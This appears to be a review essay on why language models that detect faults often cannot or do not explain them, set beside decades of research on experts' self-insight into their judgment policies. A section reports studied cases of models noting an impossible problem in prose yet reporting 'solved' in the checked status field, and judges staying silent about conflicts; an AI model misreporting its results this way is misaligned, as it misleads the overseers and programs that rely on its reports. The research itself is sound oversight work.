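# Measuring What a Model Detects but Cannot or Will Not Explain

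## Detecting a fault and explaining it

Language models check written work such as summaries, computer code, engineering calculations and the answers of other models. A model can return a verdict, such as "faulty" or a low score, and it can explain what is wrong, but these are separate abilities. It may reject a faulty text and then name a fault that is not there, or name none at all. Psychologists have studied the same problem in human experts since the 1960s.

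In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) asked a range of language models whether a one-sentence summary agreed with a news article, and why. The article reported that Mary Berry, a judge on a television baking show, would not follow the show from the BBC to Channel 4. The summary was correct except that it called Berry "he". GPT-4 answered no and pointed to the pronoun. Alpaca-13B, a small open model, also answered no, but gave the false reason that the article never mentions Berry announcing her departure. Scoring only the yes-or-no answers would rate the two models equally here.

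Annotators then labeled more than 3,600 such explanations from sixteen models. Only three models explained the error correctly more than half the time, and nine did so less than 10% of the time. Models that were better at detecting errors were not always better at explaining them. GPT-3.5-turbo was 5 to 10% more accurate than Claude v1.3 at detection but gave roughly half as many correct explanations. *SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) examined 350 explanations that were wrong or only partly right. The most common failure, found in 45.4% of them, was blaming an unrelated part of the summary or the document.

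The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on code with real security flaws and compared each model's stated cause with one that experts had verified. The reasoning was wrong in 30.3% of the correct verdicts. In the paper's opening example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flags a function as vulnerable but blames a call to `sprintf`. The actual bug is a call to `strncpy`, which the model praises as good practice.

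Other evidence suggests that explanation mostly follows detection. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations received full marks in 93.6% of manual ratings, and the models that detected worse also explained worse. The difference from Lu and colleagues' results probably arises partly because their ten models included some small or dated ones, such as Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5. The size of the gap between detection and explanation has to be measured for each model and task.

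### The basic terms

Discrimination is telling good items from bad ones, as shown by a model's verdicts or scores, whether or not it gives reasons. A critique is a statement in words of what is wrong with an item, specific enough for someone else to check. "Something seems off" does not qualify. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, applied this distinction when scoring judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. The judges had to catch answers citing a technical standard that a newer one had replaced, and a judge earned credit only if it gave replacement as its reason. A judge that objected to such an answer but labeled the fault "content error" earned no credit, even though it had noticed something. A model's discrimination-critique gap, or CD gap, is the amount by which its discrimination exceeds what its critiques achieve on the same scale.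 Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) introduced this measure at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

A cue is any feature of a case that may influence a judgment, such as a patient's age or an answer's length. A cue need not be a fault. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model grading summaries might recognize who wrote a summary from its style and guess that this person tends to write weak ones. Its verdicts would then be better than chance, even though it had found no flaw in any summary.

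A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each of its several dozen layers computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. Readout is the step that turns information in the activations into an answer, and it can fail even when the information is there. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested models on true and false statements, some of which contained "not". Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models (models not yet trained as assistants) did not use it in their answers. A model can therefore fail to use information in its activations even when giving a verdict, let alone when writing a critique.

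### Why a bare verdict is not enough

Developers train models partly on human ratings of their output. When raters cannot tell good output from bad, because the program is too long or the claim would take days to check, a model can learn to produce work that looks right to them but is wrong. This is the problem of scalable oversight, or how to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate.

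Saunders and colleagues tested a proposal to have a model help raters by pointing out flaws. They had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and asked other people to find what was wrong. The searchers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with up to eight model-written critiques. The share of their complaints that were valid barely changed (73% without help, 71% with it), so they were not accepting whatever the model proposed. Critiques can help even if some are wrong, because a person can check each specific complaint against the text and discard it if it fails.

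A low score gives the rater no such hold. She can believe it or not.

Even if the score is reliable enough for developers to train on, explanations may still be useful, because a critique can contain information that the human labels lack. This is the best argument that Saunders and colleagues give on the question, in an appendix they label highly speculative. Suppose nobody knows about a common type of security hole. Human labelers will mark code that contains it as safe, and a model that learns from those labels will learn to call it safe. But a person who is shown the hole may well be able to confirm that it is one. The argument seems right, but it applies only to flaws that the model can express. Saunders and colleagues concede that a model may be unable to put some problems into words, and that this could be a core difficulty of alignment.

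A false explanation can be worse than none, because a reader can at least see when an explanation is missing. A developer who trusted the report on `sprintf` would repair the wrong line and close the ticket with the vulnerability still there. Laban and colleagues compared two models that explained correctly about equally often, 21% and 24% of the time. When their explanations were not correct, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was much more likely to have given no reason, while MPT-7B-Chat was more likely to have given a plausible wrong one.

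### Four explanations of a gap

A model that rejects a faulty item without naming the fault may be unable to put what it detected into words. People have the same difficulty. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, but, as Saunders and colleagues note, hardly anyone can explain why the cat in a given photograph is not a dog. The model's verdict may rest on many weak hints that have no names. If so, pressing it for a reason is likely to produce an invented one.

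A model may also be able to state a fault but withhold it, at least from the part of the reply that someone checks. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models pairs of mechanics problems, one sound and one physically impossible, and required each reply to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem of its own and still reported "solved". Whether this counts as withholding depends on how much of the reply is read. An engineer who reads all of it will see the warning, but a program that reads only the status field will record the problem as solved. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose. A model doesn't need a motive to behave this way. Yang and Wang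 mention the hypothesis that scoring models on accuracy alone rewards answering over abstaining, though they did not design their experiment to test it.

The model may also treat the fault as too minor to mention. Eight of those 11 replies concerned a beam with a gauge reading that contradicted the mechanics. The model set the reading aside and solved the rest, as a human engineer might do with no more than a footnote. Shah and colleagues found something similar when they gave judges a record of which standards had replaced which, with the relevant entries deleted. From the documents alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When it was also given the incomplete record, it caught one. Across the judges, most of the misses came without any complaint. The judges may have treated the record as settling the question, but Shah and colleagues say they cannot tell why it happened.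 When they added an option to report that the record conflicted with the evidence, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 citations, so part of its silence came from having no way to report the conflict on the form. The other three judges used the option rarely or never, so its absence does not explain their silence.

Changing the answer format can rule out a fixed inability, but it does not show what the model had detected before the change. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Claude Opus 5 went from rejecting 12 of 30 impossible problems to rejecting all 30. It may have detected the flaws under the original format too. But the older Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30, and most of its earlier misses had not mentioned the flaw, so the new format may have prompted a check that the model had never made.

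The fourth possibility is that the measurement is wrong. Averaged over prompts, Alpaca-13B rejected 28% of the summaries with a swapped pronoun, but it also rejected 20% of the summaries with nothing wrong in them. Its "no" to the Mary Berry summary may have been little better than a guess, in which case it had detected nothing and there was nothing to explain. A general tendency to answer "faulty" also makes a model appear to detect faults that it can't explain. In the benchmark by Thorat and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 87% of the faulty summaries and explained them badly, but its accuracy on faulty and sound summaries together was only 54%. In the `sprintf` case, if the model flagged the function because `sprintf` looked dangerous, its verdict was correct by luck and its explanation accurately reported a bad reason.

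The benchmark's labels can also be wrong. Laban and colleagues looked at 101 summaries that GPT-4 had rejected but the benchmark had labeled as sound. For 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation identified a real error, at least in part.

Another model usually grades the explanations, and it can miss errors. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that correctly reports that a program uses memory after releasing it, but misidentifies the step that releases it because of an outdated comment in the code. The same comment misleads the grading model, which misses the mistake. Graders can also be too strict. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked their grader against a human annotator and found that it never passed a bad rationale but rejected 12.8% of the good ones, mostly those about critical omissions. Such rejections make the gap between detection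 and explanation look larger than it is. Their samples were also small. On hard items, 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct verdicts came with a supporting rationale, with a confidence interval from 11% to 78%. The figure of 30.3% from Lu and colleagues is better supported because their grader agreed with human experts about 95% of the time, although it was wrong more often when it reported a mismatch (9%) than when it reported a match (1.5%).

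### Two bodies of research and an order of work

Two literatures address this problem. The older one, judgment research, builds on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's 1956 lens model, which separates how well the available cues indicate the truth from how a judge uses them. From the 1960s on, psychologists compared the reasons experts gave with the cues that statistically drove their decisions, a method known as policy capturing. Experiments on this question in language models began in 2022, when Saunders and colleagues asked whether a model that can tell an answer is poor can also point out the flaw to a human.

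Research on human judgment and research on language models complement each other. Laubrock observes that researchers can only infer a human expert's use of cues from the expert's judgments, but with a language model they can record the activations, replace them and see how the answer changes. Judgment researchers, in turn, have decades of practice in comparing what judges report with what they do.

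The order of the measurements follows from the ways a gap between detection and explanation can mislead. Detection comes first, because a model that cannot tell good items from bad has nothing to explain. The next steps are to measure critique on the same items and then to find the cues behind the verdicts, since a model can be right for reasons unrelated to the fault. Once the cues are known, the model's own account of them can be scored. Probes then show whether the activations carry information that never reached the answer. Diagnosis requires all of these results and has to come before the choice of remedy, because adding a box for "flawed" to the reply form may be enough for one model but won't help a model that cannot put the fault into words.

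## What experts say and what drives their decisions

A doctor who says she prescribed a drug because of the patient's family history is claiming that she would have been less inclined to prescribe it if that history had been different. A single decision can't confirm or refute this claim, but her decisions about a hundred patients can if the patients differ in the right ways. Policy capturing uses such sets of cases to estimate how much each cue, such as family history, influences a judge's decisions. A "judge" in this field is anyone whose judgments are being studied. Some researchers call the method judgment analysis, and the two names meant the same thing in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022).

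### How to capture a policy

The researcher starts by choosing the cues. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) used 13 cues to study how British family doctors decide whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. They included the patient's cholesterol level, medical risk factors such as diabetes and a family history of heart disease, habits such as smoking, and a few facts of little medical relevance, such as whether the patient was cooperative or demanding.

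The next step is to choose the cases. With real patients, it is hard to tell which cue a doctor is responding to, because the cues are often correlated. Older patients, for example, tend to have higher blood pressure. To avoid this problem, Evans and colleagues had a computer draw the cues at random for 130 imaginary patients, and in the final set no two cues correlated above 0.20.

When the cues take only a few values, a researcher could in principle use every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added cue. In a 1969 study of stockbrokers, the psychologist Paul Slovic described companies by 11 facts with two possible values each, which makes 2,048 possible companies. He used a balanced subset of 128, one sixteenth of the total. John and Edwards (1978) explain in their review *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* that using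 this subset required him to assume that no three facts interact in the broker's mind.

Invented patients are useful only if doctors judge them as they would real ones. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) describes a check in which rheumatologists judged how severe the disease was in patients at their clinics, then judged the same observations on paper some weeks later. For a typical doctor, the two sets of judgments correlated at 0.9. A similar check on ear infections found reasonable but weaker agreement.

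The judge then works through the cases one at a time. In the cholesterol study, each doctor clicked on a line from 0 to 100% to show how likely they were to prescribe. Many researchers also repeat some cases, because no equation can predict a judge who answers the same case differently each time. Most physicians in the studies that Kirwan and colleagues reviewed were fairly consistent, with correlations above 0.7 between their first and second answers, though in some tasks a few showed no detectable consistency.

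With the judgments in hand, the researcher fits a regression for each judge separately:

J = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + error

J is the judgment, each X is the value of a cue, and the b's are the captured weights, which bring the sum as close as possible to what the judge decided. In standardized form, a weight of 0.38 for cholesterol means that when cholesterol rises by one standard deviation and the other cues stay the same, the judgment rises by 0.38 of a standard deviation. Fitting one equation to a whole group would hide differences between judges. If one doctor favors smokers and another turns them away, their weights for smoking would cancel out, and it would look as if neither doctor took smoking into account.

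Correlated cues can distort the weights badly. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, works through an example in which two cues correlate at 0.707, and the judgments correlate at 0.4 with the first cue and not at all with the second. The regression gives the first cue a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of −0.566. Hoffman points out that the second weight could appear even if the judge had never seen that cue. He proposed a corrected measure, the relative weight:

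w = b·r / R²

Here r is the cue's simple correlation with the judgments, and R² is the share of the judgments' variance that the whole equation explains. In the example R² is 0.32, so the first cue gets a relative weight of 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.32 = 1 and the second gets 0. Relative weights add up to 1 for every judge, which also makes judges easier to compare. When the researcher keeps the cues nearly independent, as in the cholesterol study, ordinary standardized weights work about as well.

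The researcher asks about the cues only after the judge has decided all the cases. In the cholesterol study, an interviewer took each cue in turn, named its two extremes and asked which made the doctor more likely to prescribe. The doctor then rated how much the cue had influenced the decisions, from 0 to 10. Hoffman instead had his judges divide 100 points among the cues. Both methods produce a set of stated weights, and the judge's self-insight is how closely these agree with the captured weights.

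The correlation between a judge's stated weights and the weights captured from their decisions can be perfect even when the two policies are quite different. John and Edwards give the example of one judge with weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 on two cues and another with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999. The two lists correlate perfectly, yet the first judge relies almost entirely on one cue and the second uses both almost equally. A better test is to predict the judge's decisions from each set of weights and measure how much less accurate the predictions from the stated weights are.

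### What the equation describes

A regression that predicts a doctor's decisions does not show how the doctor reached them. Hoffman made this point in 1960 with simple algebra. If the sum of two cues, X + Y, predicts a judge's ratings, then √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the two expressions are equal when X and Y are positive. Nobody could tell from the ratings whether the judge was adding the cues or was squaring, multiplying and taking roots.

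He borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy to describe this kind of model. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate. That formula is correct for both and helps predict how they will behave, but it leaves out the crystal structure that distinguishes them. A regression equation is likewise a correct but incomplete description of a judge.

Hoffman takes a case from a 1957 study by H. T. Martin, in which a counseling psychologist, D, rated how sociable people were from their scores on eight personality scales. D explained his method to Martin at length. He said, for instance, that two of the scales counted only as a pair, and only when both scores were very high or very low. Hoffman built an equation to match D's description, multiplying the paired scales together and giving extreme scores extra weight. Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings, while those of a plain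 weighted sum of the eight scales correlated at 0.91. D had also overrated the importance of the two pairs of scales he had described.

The fit shows that D's ratings can be predicted without his pairings. Hoffman suggests that D's thinking was simpler than D believed, but concedes that this may be a reckless conclusion to draw from one psychologist. By Hoffman's own argument, the fit can't establish that it was simpler. Weighted sums approximate much more complicated rules well, as John and Edwards note, so D may have been doing exactly what he described.

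This limits what a mismatch between stated and captured weights can establish. A doctor may sincerely remember thinking about family history with every patient, and a regression can't show that she didn't. But if she says family history changed her decisions, a regression can test whether they vary with it. The interviewer in the cholesterol study asked what had changed the doctors' decisions.

### Family doctors and cholesterol drugs

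Evans and colleagues recruited 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth in 1993. The regressions cover 33 of them and the interviews cover 34. The doctors' accounts were right about the most important cue, cholesterol level. All 34 said that a higher level made them more likely to prescribe, and cholesterol level had a significant effect on the decisions of 31 of the 33 in the regressions.

Further down the list, the doctors' accounts match their decisions less well. Of 34 doctors, 31 said that a family history of heart disease was a positive influence, and its median rating was 7 out of 10, but it had a significant effect on the decisions of only seven. Diabetes had the same median rating and a significant positive effect on the decisions of 20. Someone who read only the interviews would have thought the two cues were about equally important.

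| Cue | Doctors stating that it made them more / less likely to prescribe (of 34) | Median rating | Doctors with a significant captured weight, more / less likely (of 33) | Mean captured weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 / 0 | 9 | 31 / 0 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 / 3 | 7 | 20 / 2 | 0.15 |
| Family history | 31 / 0 | 7 | 7 / 0 | 0.06 |
| Signs of arteriosclerosis | 28 / 0 | 6 | 6 / 0 | 0.09 |
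| Patient's wish for treatment | 27 / 0 | 6 | 16 / 0 | 0.17 |
| Smoking | 11 / 19 | −3.5 | 3 / 11 | −0.09 |
| Occupation | 3 / 7 | 0 | 3 / 0 | 0.03 |
| Personality | 7 / 7 | 0 | 2 / 0 | 0.00 |

The doctors rated the patient's own wishes slightly below family history, but on average those wishes had nearly three times as much weight in their decisions.

If we add up the counts for all 13 cues, the average doctor claimed to have used about ten, and about four had a significant effect. Harries (1995), who worked on the same study, also found in her thesis *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* that an average of four of the 12 or 13 available cues influenced several kinds of prescribing decision and judgments of heart-disease risk.

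Counting significant weights exaggerates the mismatch somewhat. With 130 cases, a cue can have a small real influence and still miss the significance threshold, so a cue with a nonsignificant weight was not necessarily ignored. The mean weights are a useful check because they don't depend on a threshold, and the mean weight for diabetes is still more than twice that for family history.

The doctors' errors were mostly claims to have used cues that had little effect on their decisions. Twenty-four of the 34 doctors said that the patient's occupation made no difference, and 20 said the same of personality. Occupation had a significant effect on three doctors and personality on two. When Evans and colleagues plotted every stated weight against its captured weight, the points formed a triangle. Captured weights were close to zero when stated weights were, but spread out as stated weights rose,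 with some large and many still near zero. A doctor who says that a cue played no part is therefore probably right, but one who says that it did may not be.

Evans and colleagues think the doctors claimed cues they hadn't used because they knew which risk factors were medically relevant but found it too complex to weigh them all in their heads for each patient. If so, their ratings partly reflect what they had learned about heart disease. In an experiment by Harries, doctors had to uncover each piece of information they wanted to see. Their stated policies resembled what they looked up more than what they used, so looking at a fact may be enough to make doctors think they weighed it.

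Embarrassment is less likely to be the general explanation. Nineteen doctors told the interviewer that they were less likely to treat smokers, although smoking raises the risk of heart disease. Some said the drug would be wasted on a smoker, and others said withholding it helped them pressure the patient to quit. Many saw no point in helping people who would not help themselves. Doctors willing to say that to an interviewer had little reason to invent an interest in family history. Still, the study could not test whether any particular doctor was candid.

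### The same comparison in other experts

Kirwan and colleagues report a larger mismatch among rheumatologists. Equations fitted to the doctors' earlier judgments explained 88% of the variance in their judgments of new patients. The policies the doctors stated explained 34%, even when the doctors wrote them down after making all their judgments. Kirwan and colleagues add that such stated weights may predict no better than giving every cue the same weight.

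The mismatch between what experts say and what drives their decisions can hide disagreements between them. Two rheumatologists who shared the care of the same patients described their policies in similar terms, but one gave a lot of weight to the patient's own overall assessment and the other ignored it. Two other doctors explained how they diagnosed ear infections from the look of the eardrum. Their stated rules matched in 80% of cases, but the rules inferred from their decisions matched in 58%.

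Discussion alone did not help much either. Two clinicians who were trying to select patients for a trial in the same way made judgments that correlated at 0.63. After they discussed their decisions in detail for an hour, their judgments on new patients correlated at 0.64. Each then saw a chart of both captured policies, and after another hour of discussion the correlation rose to 0.76. With only two people, this is more an anecdote than a result, but it fits the idea that the charts showed the clinicians something they had been unable to tell each other.

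By 1971 there were enough such comparisons for Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein to review, and they concluded that there were "serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights". John and Edwards quote this conclusion in order to dispute it. One recurring discrepancy is that stated weights are flatter than captured ones, meaning that people spread importance over many cues while their decisions depend heavily on a few. John and Edwards mention it in Hoffman's data and in a 1970 study of judgments about the economic growth of poor countries, where people reported using far more of the four available cues than had a significant effect.

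The fault may lie in how researchers ask. A rating from 0 to 10 is crude, and judges might do better if they distributed points or compared pairs of cues. Cook and Stewart tested this in 1975 with seven methods of eliciting weights. They used two tasks, choosing applicants for financial aid based on three cues and choosing graduate students based on seven cues. John and Edwards report the results as the share of variance in people's actual choices that each set of weights explained.

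| Source of the weights | Financial aid (3 cues) | Graduate admission (7 cues) |
|---|---|---|
| Captured by regression | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Stated, average of seven methods | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Equal weight for every cue | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The methods differed little, though dividing 100 points did slightly better than the others on both tasks. A better questionnaire would therefore probably not have helped the rheumatologists much. But the table also shows that stated weights can be useful. They closed about two-thirds of the gap between equal weights and captured weights on the first task, and about half on the second. The participants had partial knowledge of their own policies, a good deal more than Kirwan and colleagues found. Cook and Stewart did not test the regression weights on new cases, which slightly favors the regression, though the figures above include a statistical correction for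 this.

The number of cues may partly explain the difference between studies. Three facts are easier to keep track of than 13, and Cook and Stewart's participants did worse with seven cues than with three. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the two tasks also differ in other ways.

### The lens model equation

Measures of self-insight compare how judges say they decide with how they actually decide, but they don't show whether the judgments are accurate. The cholesterol study could not have measured accuracy, because its patients were imaginary and had no true outcomes. When the truth is known, researchers can include it by using Brunswik's lens model. In this model, the judge cannot see the truth directly, such as whether a patient has a disease, and has to infer it through cues, as if through a lens. A researcher can fit one regression relating the cues to the truth and another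 relating them to the judgment.

The lens model equation follows in a few steps. Put both the truth and the judgments into standard units, with a standard deviation of 1, and regress each on the same cues. Each then splits into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. The predicted part has a standard deviation of R, the multiple correlation of that regression, and the remainder has one of √(1−R²). Regression leaves remainders uncorrelated with the cues, so the predicted part on one side cannot correlate with the remainder on the other. Only two sources of agreement between judgment and truth are left, the two predicted parts and the two remainders:

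r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, or "achievement": the correlation between judgments and truth.
- R_e is the predictability of the world: how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth.
- R_s is the consistency of the judge: how well the judge's captured weights reproduce the judgments.
- G is matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the world does.
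- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is above zero when the judge picks up something valid that the weighted sums miss, such as an unlisted cue or a telling combination of cues.

Suppose R_e is 0.8, R_s is 0.9 and C is 0. The second term is then zero, and accuracy is 0.72 × G. A judge with G = 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.36, and a judge with G = 0.95 has an accuracy of 0.68. Both judges predict equally predictable outcomes and are equally consistent, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from which cues they rely on. Making the weaker judge perfectly consistent would raise that judge's accuracy only to 0.40.

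"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for R_s, because a judge can have a low R_s either by being erratic or by steadily following a rule that no weighted sum can reproduce. Hoffman separated the two by having people judge the same profiles twice, several days apart. After he corrected for their unsteadiness, a weighted sum explained essentially all the variance in one person's judgments of intelligence, but left 17.7% unexplained in another's. The second person apparently followed some rule that the weighted sum didn't capture.

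The lens model equation doesn't include the weights judges say they use. A judge with a G of 0.95 is therefore just as accurate whether she can describe her policy perfectly or can't name a single cue. A judge with full self-insight may still have a bad policy, so accuracy and self-insight need to be measured separately.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), the working paper for a meta-analysis published in 2008, collected lens model statistics from five decades of research. Its data cover 259 task environments from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgments. Average accuracy was 0.55. The world's predictability averaged 0.79, the judges' consistency 0.80 and matching 0.81, with a median for matching of 0.91. On average, people were fairly good at relying on the right cues. They did worse in tasks with more than three cues, where matching averaged 0.71,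 compared with 0.88 in tasks with two or three.

Replacing the judges with regressions fitted to their own past decisions would, on average, have made the decisions more accurate. A regression applies the judge's weights without lapses, so its R_s is 1 and its accuracy is G × R_e. That product averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves.

C averaged only 0.05, which suggests that weighted sums of the listed cues captured most of what the judges knew. That figure may be too low, because Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for the many papers that did not report C. C averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave the judges the cue values, but 0.13 when the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that the judges in the second group were using information the researchers had left out of their equations. A doctor who cites something outside the researcher's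 list may therefore be right about her own decisions, but the regression will have no weight for it to compare with what she says.

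## How far experts lack insight into their decisions

The family doctors who overstated the influence of family history could have named it without examining their decisions, because every doctor learns that heart disease runs in families. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people's explanations of their judgments generally come from common knowledge of this kind. When asked to explain a judgment, people consider whether a given influence would be a plausible cause, and they answer from theories they share with everyone around them. They may feel that they are observing their own minds, but on this view they have little or no direct access to how they reached the judgment, and their explanations are correct only when the theory happens to fit the case.

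### Reasons as guesses

In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

Nisbett and Bellows tested the theory more closely in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson report in the same article. Women read the file of an applicant for a crisis counselor job. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each fact had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how much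 they would like someone if they knew she was physically attractive.

| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with the facts' actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers correctly identified what had affected their ratings of intelligence but were wrong about what had affected their other ratings. In both cases they said much the same as people who had never seen the file. Nisbett and Wilson argue that readers were right about intelligence because our culture has clear rules about what shows it, so the theory most people share was correct. They conclude that a correct report is not evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than that of an observer who knows only the general situation.

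Nisbett and Wilson applied the same reasoning to policy capturing. Clinicians and stockbrokers had shown at least some agreement between their stated and captured weights. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since a clinician could recite the weights from a textbook before seeing a single case. They proposed that researchers also ask judges what weights an average or ideal colleague would use, or what weights they had learned to use. Judges' reports about themselves are evidence of self-insight only if they predict the captured weights better than these answers do. Harries found that doctors' stated policies agreed with one another more than their captured policies did, as one would expect if the doctors were describing a common doctrine. However, noise in the captured weights could produce the same pattern.

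The evidence for the strong claim is weaker than its fame suggests. Each reader in the job experiment judged one applicant, so Nisbett and Bellows could estimate the effect of the spilled coffee only by comparing group averages, and each correlation in the table rests on five such averages. The results don't show how any single reader weighed the information. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies can't show that people could never be accurate.

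*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the comparison with observers is confounded if similar answers count as evidence that subjects lack access. A reader who remembers being impressed by an applicant's grades will cite the grades, and so will an observer who is guessing. Similar answers therefore don't show whether the reader has access, but if her answers were clearly more accurate than the observer's, that would show she knows something the observer doesn't.

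In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) offer another reading of the stocking study. If shoppers look at the pairs from left to right and prefer the current pair whenever it seems no worse than the last, they will always choose the rightmost of several identical pairs. A shopper who follows this rule has compared quality throughout, so she is right to say that she decided on quality. Newell and Shanks argue that saying position unconsciously influenced her is like saying that someone who took the last apartment she saw, on a Thursday, was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

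This is a good reply to the claim that the shoppers invented their reasons, though nobody asked them whether they had compared the pairs in sequence. It doesn't make their denials true. A shopper can describe her reasoning correctly and still be wrong that position made no difference, if she would have picked another pair from a different arrangement.

### Recognizing one's own policy

People may know more about their judgment policies than they can express by dividing 100 points among a dozen cues. Reilly and Doherty tried an easier task in a 1989 article and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). They showed student judges a set of captured policies, each displayed as a profile of how heavily one person relied on each cue, and asked them to find their own. The students did so far more often than expected by chance.

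People could pick out their own policy from a lineup, and Reilly and Doherty called this degree of insight "astonishing". But when the same people stated their weights, these agreed only poorly to moderately with the weights captured from their judgments, as in earlier research. According to Newell and Shanks, the captured weights also predicted almost every participant's new judgments better than the stated weights did.

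Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, repeated the test with 32 family doctors. Ten months earlier, the doctors had taken part in a policy-capturing study and rated the importance of each cue. Each doctor now saw 12 bar charts of captured weights, one of them their own, and chose the three that seemed closest to their policy. Their choices included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They did about as well, at 50%, when the charts showed importance ratings instead.

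Some students in the earlier work had recognized their stated policies because they remembered particular numbers. The doctors are unlikely to have done this, since they were shown bar charts after ten months. Still, their success was modest. A hit rate of 48% means that about three in ten recognized the chart, assuming the rest guessed.

Doctors' ability to recognize their own policies also doesn't show what they were aware of while deciding. Ogilvie and Carruthers, in a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review, suggest that seeing the right chart may trigger an implicit memory of a policy that the person never consciously followed. This possibility matters more for a theory of consciousness than for finding out what a doctor's policy is.

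Like Harries's thesis, the second study by Harries, Evans and Dennis, with 30 doctors, found that the doctors' ratings of influence resembled what they had looked at, not the captured weights. Both studies are consistent with doctors knowing how much attention they pay to each piece of information.

This account credits people with more insight than Nisbett and Wilson did, because it bases people's reports partly on their memory of what they did. The two accounts are compatible, since a doctor's theory of heart disease also guides where she looks. Harries found support for both.

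### What a fair test requires

A low match between stated and captured weights counts against the judge only if the researcher asked the right question in the right way. Newell and Shanks set out four criteria for a fair test of awareness:

- **Reliability:** Factors that don't influence the judgment, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not influence the report either.
- **Relevance:** The questions should target only information that bears on the judgment.
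- **Immediacy:** The researcher should ask during the judgment, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterward.
- **Sensitivity:** The conditions should make recall as easy as possible, for instance by showing the judge the same cues again.

Most policy-capturing studies fail to meet several of these criteria. The judge rates each cue only once, after a hundred or more cases, whereas the regression uses the judge's decisions on every case. The judge may also take a question about a cue's "importance" to mean its importance for the disease, when the researcher meant its importance for the judge's decisions.

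Better questions seem to reveal more insight. Newell and Shanks describe a 2006 experiment by Lagnado and colleagues in which people learning a prediction task rated their reliance on each cue after every prediction. The ratings correlated strongly with the captured weights, and making these ratings did not change how accurately people predicted. In a 2000 study, Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews to draw out the policies of 19 flight instructors. For 12 of them, the policy from the interview predicted their judgments better than the captured weights did. The first study used novices and the second was small, so they show that good insight is possible but not how common it is among experts.

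Relevance is the hardest criterion to apply. Sher and Winkielman, in another commentary on the review, point out that what is relevant to a behavior depends on what causes it. A researcher with a slightly wrong theory of the causes will ask about the wrong thing. A skeptic could also use this criterion to dismiss almost any failure of insight by proposing another decision rule that the judge might have reported correctly if asked.

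Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes self-insight studies as trying to recover a judge's policy twice, once through regression and once by asking the judge. Either attempt can fail, but researchers usually treat the regression as the truth and blame the judge for any mismatch.

Rakow and his coworkers had a formula that used seven cues to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When they analyzed its predictions with the same linear regression they used on human judges, only five cues were significant. By the usual reasoning, a judge with the same results who correctly reported using seven cues would be said to have overestimated the number. The count of significant cues in the cholesterol study could likewise miss cues that were used.

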